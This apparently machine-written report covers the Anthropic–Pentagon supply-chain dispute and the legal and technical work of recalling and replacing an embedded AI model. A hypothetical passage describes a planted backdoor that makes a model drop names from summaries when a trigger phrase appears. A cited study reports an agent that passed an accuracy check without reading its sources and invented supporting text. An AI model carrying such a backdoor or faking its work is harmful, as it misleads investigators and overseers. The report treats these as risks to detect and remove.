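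According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the risk remained even though Anthropic had no kill switch, because the Department would need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The same source quotes the majority's answer on this point, which accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

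The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had promoted its safety limits since its founding, yet the Department gave it a contract in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Department acted against the company only after talks over contract terms failed.

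This reading of section 4713 could cover a recall. The statute applies to manipulation of a product's "maintenance, disposition, or retirement" as well as its design. A developer that withdraws a faulty version is controlling the product's retirement to deny people its use. Under the majority's definitions, the developer's good intentions would not exempt it. No court has applied the statute to a recall, and an agency would still have to determine that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security. A department that welcomed the warning would have no reason to exclude the supplier, but a developer already in a dispute with its customer would have to take the possibility seriously.

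Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise Anthropic's exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She saw Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of contractual limits instead. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under her reading, section 4713 would pose little risk to a developer that openly announced a recall and explained the fault.

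The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes. But they conflict over why the Department acted, since Judge Lin found retaliation for speech and the D.C. Circuit found a disagreement over a contract term. Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other.

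According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could agree to rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

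In April, the D.C. Circuit had also refused to pause the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Courts would probably be similarly reluctant to grant a developer an emergency order to take its model out of a wartime system, even if it could show that the danger went beyond its own finances.

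### The argument over an "operational veto"

When Hegseth announced the exclusion, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The concern is reasonable. Commanders plan around the tools they have, and losing one halfway through an operation can cost lives. If a supplier has the right to decide that an operation falls outside its terms, commanders cannot be sure the tool will be available when they need it. Commanders also answer to an elected government, while a company's executives answer to its board and shareholders.

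The government's best example was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on January 3, 2026, the only operation that Anthropic is known to have questioned. Media reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology, though Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. In the D.C. Circuit majority's view, the episode still left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to such uncertainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

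Anthropic based its case for limits partly on its understanding of Claude's capabilities, edge cases and failure modes. When Amodei explained this to the Department in January, he said the company was not second-guessing how the Department ran its operations. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Suppliers of other military equipment also set operating limits. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, states the speed above which a wing may fail, and people do not regard that limit as a veto over the air force.

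The comparison fits Anthropic's limit concerning targeting better than its ban on mass surveillance. The developer and the Department can both test whether a model reliably picks out a target. The surveillance ban also had a practical basis, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also depended on Anthropic's view that existing law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, and the government has a stronger claim to decide whether that is so.

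The evidence that Anthropic held a literal veto is weak. It could not shut down a deployed copy, and its two limits had applied for as long as the Department had used Claude. The government's stronger argument is about dependence over time, since the Department needs new versions, only the developer can train them, and officials cannot fully inspect them. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies to every supplier of such models, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's.

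A recall differs from a usage limit because the model may already be failing and the developer may be the only one who knows. The government has good reason to control when the shutdown happens, since it knows which operations are under way and what could replace the model. The developer can reasonably insist that the agency learn of the fault at once and stop relying on the model as soon as it safely can. The standard terms protect the government's control over timing but give the developer no deadline it can enforce.

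### A grave fault in month 8 of 24

Suppose an agency buys a model directly from a developer on the standard commercial terms, for $1 million a month over 24 months. In month 8 the developer finds a planted backdoor in the version the agency uses. When a certain phrase appears in a document, the model leaves some names out of its summary. The agency uses those summaries to decide whom to investigate.

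The developer should warn the contracting officer immediately, through a secure channel if the details are classified. Under paragraph (o) of clause 52.212-4, the developer has guaranteed that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. If it hides the fault and keeps sending invoices, it risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly submits false claims.

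The developer can then offer a repair. Under paragraph (a), the agency can demand a repair or replacement at no extra charge, so it may want this too. The developer might propose a version from before the tampering or a newly trained one. But if the contract names a particular version, paragraph (c) requires both sides to agree to the change in writing, and the agency may have to approve the substitute's security before using it.

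The agency might prefer to end the contract altogether. If it terminates for convenience at the end of month 8, the developer keeps roughly $8 million for the work done and can claim its reasonable termination costs. The developer loses the remaining $16 million in revenue, but it does not breach the contract by asking the agency to terminate.

The case is hard when an agency believes the warning but still wants to keep the model until month 14, when a substitute will be ready. The developer can object in writing, propose a filter for the trigger phrase, recommend that staff check every summary by hand, and ask the agency to confirm that it accepts the risk. But it has to continue the service while they argue.

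If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it could stop the service anyway. The agency could then terminate for cause under paragraph (m) and buy a replacement. If the replacement costs $1.5 million a month for the remaining 16 months, the agency pays $24 million for work that would have cost it $16 million, and it can seek the extra $8 million from the developer. Paragraph (f) excuses failures that are beyond a supplier's control and happen without its fault, but it would be difficult to apply to a backdoor in the developer's own model. The developer could argue that supplying a model it knew to be compromised would itself have broken the contract. A board or court would rule on that argument only after the developer had stopped the service. If it found the termination for cause improper, it would treat it as a termination for convenience.

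The $8 million may be the smaller risk. A default can count against a company when it bids for other federal work, and an angry department might try to exclude it under section 4713. Anthropic told Judge Lin that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but those measures went well beyond section 4713 and included a ban on business with defence contractors. Exclusion can still spread beyond the original customer. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

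If an integrator held the contract instead, the developer would warn the integrator, and the developer's right to stop would depend on their subcontract. If the subcontract allowed suspension for a security fault, the developer could withdraw lawfully, but the integrator would still have to deliver a working system to the agency. Under an other transaction agreement, the developer's right to stop would depend on the terms it had negotiated before month 1.

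## Finding, replacing and confirming removal of an embedded model

Once an agency and a developer agree to withdraw a model, the agency has to find every system that uses it, replace it and check that no copy still answers requests. This might take an afternoon for a single chatbot. It takes much longer when an integrator has built the model into a product, because prompts, tools, search indexes and staff routines have been adapted to it.

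### Finding every use

Direct use is the easiest to find. If the agency pays a developer or cloud reseller for the model, it can use its bills and access keys to trace the systems involved. If the agency runs its own copy, its administrators should know which servers hold the weights. Use inside an integrator's product, such as Claude inside Palantir's Maven, is easier to miss because the contract and the interface may show only the product's name.

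A subcontractor, such as a translation firm, may run agency documents through the model on its own computers. The agency has no contract with the subcontractor, so it has to ask through the prime contractor.

Software that the model helped to write keeps running after the developer withdraws the model. That does no harm if the model was withdrawn because it misread satellite pictures. If the fault was a planted backdoor, or a tendency to leave security holes in code, the agency also has to review the code the model wrote. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 public code changes that appeared to move applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Of these, 43% carried a note crediting an AI coding assistant. Some of these notes name the model, so reviewers can search for it, but a missing note does not prove that a person wrote the code.

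Kim also looked at where developers had put the retired model's name. In 94% of the changes, they had to edit the program itself, not just a settings or documentation file, and in 26% they had to change the name in three or more files. An agency that searched only its settings files would miss most uses.

The federal government already makes agencies list their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, covers uses in preparation, on trial, in service or retired. Agencies must include AI embedded in other systems and AI that a third party developed or bought for them, so the list should cover integrators' products. GovExec (2026) reported a 105% rise from 1,757 entries, which puts the latest inventory at about 3,600. The starting figure is uncertain, because ExecutiveGov's *OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth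 in federal AI use* gives roughly 2,133 for the same year.

These inventories leave out the uses that matter most for a military recall. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies need not report national-security uses. FedScoop reports that the lists also omit research that agencies don't plan to put into use, and that agencies have been confused about what to include. GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied generative AI at twelve agencies but reviewed the inventories of only eleven, leaving out the Defense Department's. OMB has also created a separate category for widely used commercial tools, so a common chatbot may have no entry of its own.

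Even a complete inventory would list uses, while a recall applies to particular model versions, so someone would still have to match each use to the versions it relies on. An entry such as "summarises benefit claims" may involve three models, and one faulty version may serve forty entries.

An agency could instead switch the model off and see what breaks, but some systems fail without showing it. Two researchers checked a sample of Kim's code changes by hand and identified 180 real migrations. In 14 of them, about 8%, the application had disguised the failure, for instance by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. A program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An intelligence tool that failed this way might report that it had found nothing of interest, and its users could take that as good news.

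### What ties a system to one model

Changing models takes more work when the agency or its contractors have built more around the old one. Kim found that developers whose applications used only prompts added a median of 6 lines of code when they changed models. The median was 63 lines for applications that let the model use tools, 155 for those that searched a document collection and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. Only 62 of the 3,931 changes in this comparison involved fine-tuning, so the 693 figure is rough. In a smaller sample checked by hand, the three more complex types all needed between 224 and 411 lines. Line counts leave out testing and approval, which may take a government agency longer than editing the code.

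#### Prompts and fine-tuning

A prompt is the written instruction that an application sends with each request. Developers adjust its wording until the model works as intended, and the adjustments suit that model's particular weaknesses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well this tuning carries over by optimising a prompt for each of eleven models and then testing it on the others. On 400 reasoning questions, the benefit of the tuning did not carry over, and the borrowed prompts slightly lowered accuracy, by an average of 1.4% compared with the recipient's ordinary prompt.

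Prompts also leave things out. If the old model always put the main finding first, nobody had a reason to ask for it, and the next model may not do it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Before changing models, an agency therefore has to write down what its staff have come to expect as well as what the prompt says.

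Fine-tuning makes a model harder to replace. The agency or its integrator trains the model further on its own examples, such as thousands of reports that analysts have labelled, which changes the model's weights. Nobody can transfer those changes to another company's model, so the agency has to repeat the training, which requires the original examples and permission to reuse them. If a contractor prepared the examples and did not keep them, staff may have to label new ones.

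#### Tools and agent workflows

A model uses a tool, such as a database search, by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software then runs the search and returns the result. Companies train their models on different formats, so a substitute can interpret the task correctly and still fail to operate the tools. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research system that worked unchanged with another model from the same family but needed repairs to work with one from a different family. In one fault, the serving software added stray markers to about 3% of tool names, and the model then produced malformed requests.

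*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes how engineers at the chipmaker Infineon moved an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps with tools, between Claude, GPT-5.1 and the open model Qwen. The agent's job was to find values in the technical datasheets of electronic components. Qwen passed the accuracy check without opening any datasheets, and it invented source text to support its answers. The cause was a setting that required answers in a fixed format. On Claude the setting applied only to the final answer, but on Qwen's servers it applied from the first word, so the model could not write a tool request. The engineers discovered this by reading the log of tool calls. The move produced six failures, two of which raised no error.

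The software that runs an agent can affect its performance as much as the model does. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested the same models inside four such programs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in one and 69.8% in another, while GLM-5.1 scored about 78 or 79% in all four. A model that leads a public ranking may therefore do poorly inside an integrator's product. *MuninAI* cites an earlier benchmark in which a stronger model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse.

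Some workflows still work after the model is replaced. *FlowScout* (2026) generated workflows with GPT-4o-mini, then ran them unchanged on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, where they kept about 98% of their original task-solving score. Its design separates the plan from the details of each tool, and the software chooses the tool and its inputs only when the workflow runs. An agency should find it much easier to replace a model if its integrator built the system this way.

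#### Search indexes

Many government systems search a document collection and pass the best matches to a language model. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same to each question, and the index finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The embedding model is usually separate from the language model that writes the answer, so an agency that withdraws only the language model can keep its index.

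If the embedding model itself must be removed, the index must be too, because the numbers that different models produce are not comparable. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that this applies even to two versions of the same model. Reprocessing 138 million documents took more than ten hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a billion would take days. An isolated network may have less computing power to spare.

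Several researchers have looked for ways to avoid that work. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained a small program to translate the new model's numbers into the old model's, so that the old index could stay in use. It recovered 95–99% of the search quality of a complete rebuild. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old model, and that most do not. In one typical upgrade, the share of relevant documents among the top ten results rose from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so an adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new model's quality just to match the old one. The best of five types reached 64%.

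Another method searches the old index for candidate documents and ranks them with the new model, which processes the remaining documents in the background. In the same upgrade, this method's search quality came within 0.0023 of the new model's after 26.4% of the documents had been processed. But the old embedding model still has to process every question, so an agency cannot use this method if that model is faulty. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can retire the old index until the new model has processed every document.

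#### Users' habits

Staff learn where a model goes wrong and check those places. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, told Scientific American she worried that early in a change, people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. According to the article, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the heaviest users are likely to suffer most because they have built the most customised ways of working. These are an expert's expectations rather than measurements, but they imply that more errors could get through at first even if the replacement makes fewer.

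### Testing the replacement

A better model can still break a working system because it can get cases wrong that the old model got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips.

Suppose an agency tests an old model and its replacement on 1,000 reports. The old model classifies 800 correctly. The new model gets 40 of those 800 wrong but gets 90 of the other 200 right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The 40 reports that only the old model classified correctly are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that become negative flips, which here is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. If those 40 reports all concern one region, the analysts who cover it will find the new model much worse.

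In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave early large-scale evidence that the behaviour of commercial GPT models shifted between dated versions. Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips across many updates and tasks, in some cases at rates above 60%. They were more common when the old and new models were close in overall quality. This matters for a recall, because an agency in a hurry will often look for a substitute about as good as the model it is losing. *MUSCLE* also describes an add-on that reduced the flips, but training one requires access to the model's weights.

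In the most careful recent measurement, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. The repetition matters because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the models' labels at random as a check, they almost never found a change using the same method.

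| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
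| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so these shares probably overstate what would happen with easy, routine work. Their result on instructions is more directly useful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marker ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format would therefore fail more often, though a person reading the answers might notice no decline.

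*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that kind of failure in a working product, Tursio, a search tool that turns plain questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but the same prompts passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting instructions, and GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that the software could not read. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The team then assembled another 110 questions from real use, because the existing tests could not detect failures in work they did not cover.

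A replacement model does not always need a longer prompt. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. For one of the new models, they tried rewriting the prompt manually and with two automatic optimisers, but no new version was clearly better than the old prompt. The result probably differs from Tursio's because a database executes Tursio's queries and rejects small errors, whereas people read most of what the customer-service system writes.

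Casey and colleagues' procedure is a good pattern for an agency:

1. Start with models that have already passed checks on privacy, licensing, cost and availability.
2. Drop any that cannot produce the required output format.
3. Compare the rest with the old model on correct answers, on how often they decline to answer and on speed.
4. Check the style, adjust the prompt if necessary and test again.
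5. Choose a model, or a combination, that covers every place where the system runs.

Two OpenAI open-weight models failed at the format stage. Three other models showed no clear improvement over Claude 3 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers but cost more and was unavailable in several regions. The company mainly chose Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper and available in every region. A defence agency could face a similar choice if the best substitute were not approved for its classified network.

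Casey and colleagues also checked the software that marked the answers. Their best automatic marker accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers on the company's own test, compared with 10% on a public one. They corrected for these errors statistically, using a small set of answers that people had graded. An agency that relies on automatic marking without checking it against human grading could approve a model that is worse than it looks.

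Replacing a model may disrupt detailed prompts more than simple ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a search result answers a query. In all six model families studied, new versions lost abilities that earlier ones had. In nearly all the families, the losses were greater with a prompt that included a detailed marking scheme than with a simple one. The losses became smaller as a model family matured. These findings suggest testing the most detailed prompts first.

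Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs that a case will go wrong, such as a model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, across five pairs of open models and three kinds of task. The best sign varied with the task and the pair. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, which works for a routine upgrade but not for a recall, where the agency has to stop using that model. The agency would have to send those cases to a person instead. It should also save the old model's answers to the test set for comparison before shutting the model down.

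### Security approval

The official who granted a system's authority to operate must decide whether a new model changes the risk enough to need another review. The usual test is whether the change is significant. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP is the federal programme that assesses cloud services so that each agency does not have to do the whole assessment itself. Its approval covers the cloud service, but the agency must still authorise its own system.

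Cloud companies used to ask permission before making a significant change. Ignyte, a vendor of compliance software, estimates that getting it could take three to four months. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that companies could notify the government instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which become mandatory for existing services from January 2027, with a grace period for older approvals until June. Some services may therefore still follow the old process in December 2026.

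Under the new rules, adding a model to an approved AI service is an ordinary change if federal data does not reach any new service. The cloud company can make the change and notify its customers within 10 business days of finishing. Bringing in a new outside AI service is a "transformative" change, which requires notice 30 business days (about six weeks) before work starts and again 10 business days before. Removing or replacing an outside service that handles much of the product's information is also transformative, so removing the faulty model could require the same notice.

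In an emergency, the company may act first and supply the notices, documents and security assessment later. A planted backdoor would presumably qualify, but a model that had merely become less reliable might not. The company would then have to either wait six weeks or argue its case with FedRAMP.

A substitute from a cloud service without FedRAMP approval needs a full assessment. GSA (2025) reported that this had taken more than a year on average and now took about five weeks. A month later, FedRAMP (2025) reported that its own final review took under 30 days. These figures cover the government's part and probably leave out much of a company's preparation. To qualify for a priority route for AI services, a company has to show that it can meet the requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). The streamlined programme behind these improvements is still new. It granted its first full certification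 at one of its main security levels on October 29, 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

The Defense Department adds its own authorisation process, which sorts cloud work into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, from low-risk unclassified data to Secret information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants a cloud service a provisional authorisation for a level, which a military organisation then relies on when issuing its own authority to operate, as Defense Daily's *DISA Approves 23 Cloud Service Offerings* explains. The current security guide dates from December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*.

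HSToday's *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations* reported that, at level 2, DISA accepts services that have a moderate FedRAMP approval without issuing a separate written decision. The higher levels require more. According to an old ExecutiveGov report, DISA's assessment usually took three months, but the Department has since tried to speed up approvals, so that number is a rough guide at best.

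| Change | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Another model in an AI service that FedRAMP has approved | Notice to customers afterwards | No waiting period |
| New outside AI service in an approved product | Notice before work starts | 30 business days |
| Emergency change | Action first, notices and assessment afterwards | No waiting period |
| Cloud service with no FedRAMP approval | Full assessment | About five weeks in GSA's 2025 figure, plus preparation |
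| Cloud service for Defense Department levels 4 to 6 | DISA's provisional authorisation, then the user's authority to operate | Usually three months for DISA's part, by an old estimate |

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department to move faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which must be a main criterion in future purchases. Hegseth's memo, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, also calls for rapid "reciprocity", meaning that one office accepts another's security approval. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth created a team that can waive some requirements.

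These orders should shorten the wait for a replacement, and they suggest that officials consider 30 days possible, but they do not show that the Department routinely meets that target. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another on classified networks was simple, but Kahn described software changes inside the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months. Both can be right, since a model may be simple to install even if getting permission to use it is slow.

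Faster approval during a recall can raise the risk of missing a fault in the substitute, because the agency may scrutinize it less. Earlier tests already missed a fault in the model being removed. The agency can reduce this risk by approving the substitute for a few low-stakes tasks first.

### Running both models, retraining and switching over

In a planned retirement, the safest method is to run the old and new models together for a while. Each request goes to both, staff see only the old model's answer, and testers study the cases where the two disagree. With a search index, engineers build the new index beside the old one, check it and then redirect searches to it. The agency pays for two systems during this period. Zhao and colleagues note that a second index doubles the storage and that every new document has to be added to both.

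How long the old and new models should run side by side depends on how rare the important errors are. Suppose the new model makes a serious new mistake in 0.5% of cases. The chance of seeing no such mistake is about 61% in 100 cases (0.995 to the power of 100) and below 1% in 1,000. An office that handles 20 reports a day would need 50 working days to reach 1,000 cases, although it could get there sooner by also running both models on old reports.

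A recall may not allow parallel running, which keeps the faulty model in use. If the fault is modest, such as poor accuracy on one subject, the agency can block that subject and keep using the old model for the rest. If the fault is a backdoor or misaligned behaviour, the old model should not have access to live data or tools. The agency can compare the substitute's answers with saved ones, or run the old model on stored reports in a sealed test system. Meanwhile, staff may have to do the work by hand, which is slower, or switch to a substitute that the agency approved in advance.

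Staff retraining should concentrate on what has changed, because general instruction in how to use a chatbot will not help an analyst who already knows the old model well. The negative flips from testing are better teaching material, since they are real tasks that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Supervisors could also require a second check on every answer for the first few weeks, including on tasks where the old model rarely failed.

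Administrators can move one office or one task at a time to the new model and return to manual work if errors rise. They then have to point the software at the new model, cut off access to the old one, and remove the old one from any list of automatic fallbacks. Otherwise, when the new model responds too slowly, the software may send the request to the model the agency has recalled.

Applications that still call the old model should show an obvious error. The disguised failures in Kim's study came from software that programmers had designed to keep running despite errors. Kim also found that only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, so many developers may have replaced a model without measuring whether the new one did the job.

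### Confirming that the model is gone

The easiest evidence to collect is the request log. If the serving software records every call, administrators can check that calls have fallen to zero. They have to watch long enough to catch rare uses, because a program that prepares a quarterly report might call the model only once every three months, and a 30-day check could miss it. Logs also cover only the servers that produce them, so they will not show an unrecorded copy on a test machine.

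To find such copies, administrators can search for the weights file. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies even if someone has renamed them. Compressing the weights to fit a smaller computer or fine-tuning them changes the hash, so a hash search misses those copies, which may still have the original fault. The search therefore also has to use file sizes, installation records and the records of anyone who fine-tuned the model.

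A removed model may survive in backups. An agency may copy whole disks every night and keep the copies for months or years, and deleting one file from an old backup is often impractical. The stored copy is not running, so it does not extend the removal time. But if a server fails and an administrator restores last month's backup, the old weights and settings return. The agency can record which backups contain the model, let them expire on schedule and block the file from loading after a restoration. If it encrypted those backups with a separate key, it can destroy the key to make them unreadable.

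Some copies of a recalled model should be kept, because investigators may need the weights to find out how a backdoor works or whether it affected earlier decisions. Kim notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. A recall can end all use of a model while the developer or an investigator holds a locked copy, provided that someone keeps a record of who can open it.

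An agency depends on contractors to confirm that a model has been removed from systems outside its own. A contractor can do this with a certificate, a signed statement that it has stopped using the model and deleted its copies. To be useful, the certificate should name the exact version, the systems affected, the date of last use, any remaining backups and the subcontractors that gave the same assurance. A contractor that knowingly lies to get paid risks a case under the False Claims Act. An honest contractor can still be wrong, because it can only certify what it found in its own inventory.

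The agency can test some of these statements from outside. Kim cites two methods of "fingerprinting" a model through its answers. One sends trivial prompts many times and compares how often each answer appears, since these frequencies differ between models. The other, LLMmap, can identify the model behind an application after a few exchanges, even when the application adds hidden instructions or searches documents first. These methods could reveal that a contractor still uses the old model under a new name. They identify only the model that answers the test prompts at that moment, so they would miss a copy that handles other requests or sits unused on a disk.

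Even after every copy of a model is removed, its past output can influence its successor, because agents often keep a history of their work that the next model reads. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues changed the model partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks and compared the results with runs that used one model throughout. The new model tended to copy the previous model's methods. In the shopping tasks, a larger Qwen model normally checked its work more often than a smaller one, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it checked about as rarely as the smaller model did.

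Replacing the history with summaries reduced this copying, but it improved performance only when the larger model took over from the smaller one. The larger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the smaller model took over, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries. An emergency fallback will often be weaker than the model it replaces, so it may perform best with the full record of the withdrawn model's work.

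Choi and colleagues did not test whether backdoors or misaligned behaviour transfer this way. Until someone tests this, an agency that recalls a model for either reason would be safer to withhold the old history and accept a slower start. It can keep the original record for investigators, and staff can write a short account of each unfinished task for the new model.

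## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

The Defense Department took a little over seven months to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the removal on February 27, 2026. After 195 days a senior official said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and after 220 days the BBC reported that use had ended. Anthropic could not reach the copies on classified networks, so the Department and its contractors had to remove them.

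### From the order to the last report of use

About an hour before Anthropic's deadline for accepting the Department's contract terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. After the deadline, Hegseth barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately, in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He gave his own Department longer, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had six months to transfer its services to another provider. That period ended on August 27.

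In a memo dated March 6, Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Companies had the same 180 days to stop using the products on defence contracts. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

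The March memo set a deadline of September 2, but Davies issued a second memo on April 2 that restarted the 180-day period. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) disclosed the new deadline, September 29, 214 days after Hegseth's order. The second memo was almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

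Davies probably dropped the phrase because of a court order. A preliminary injunction from Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took effect the same day, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. The injunction stopped the government from enforcing the two social-media directives and one of the two supply-chain designations, but it left officials free to take other lawful action, such as changing suppliers.

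The instruction took months to reach some of the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on May 21, 49 days after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technology for the service, formally notified its contractors on July 9, when the Department had already used 98 of its 180 days. Contractors had until August 1 to report every use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them. The laboratory wanted the last four weeks of the 180 days for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard about the September date earlier, but those who learned of it from the July notice had 54 days to comply.

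Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, the day the original six months ran out, but the Department continued removing Claude. A week later, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was not fully united on Anthropic but that the Pentagon's position had not changed. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, four days before the deadline (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

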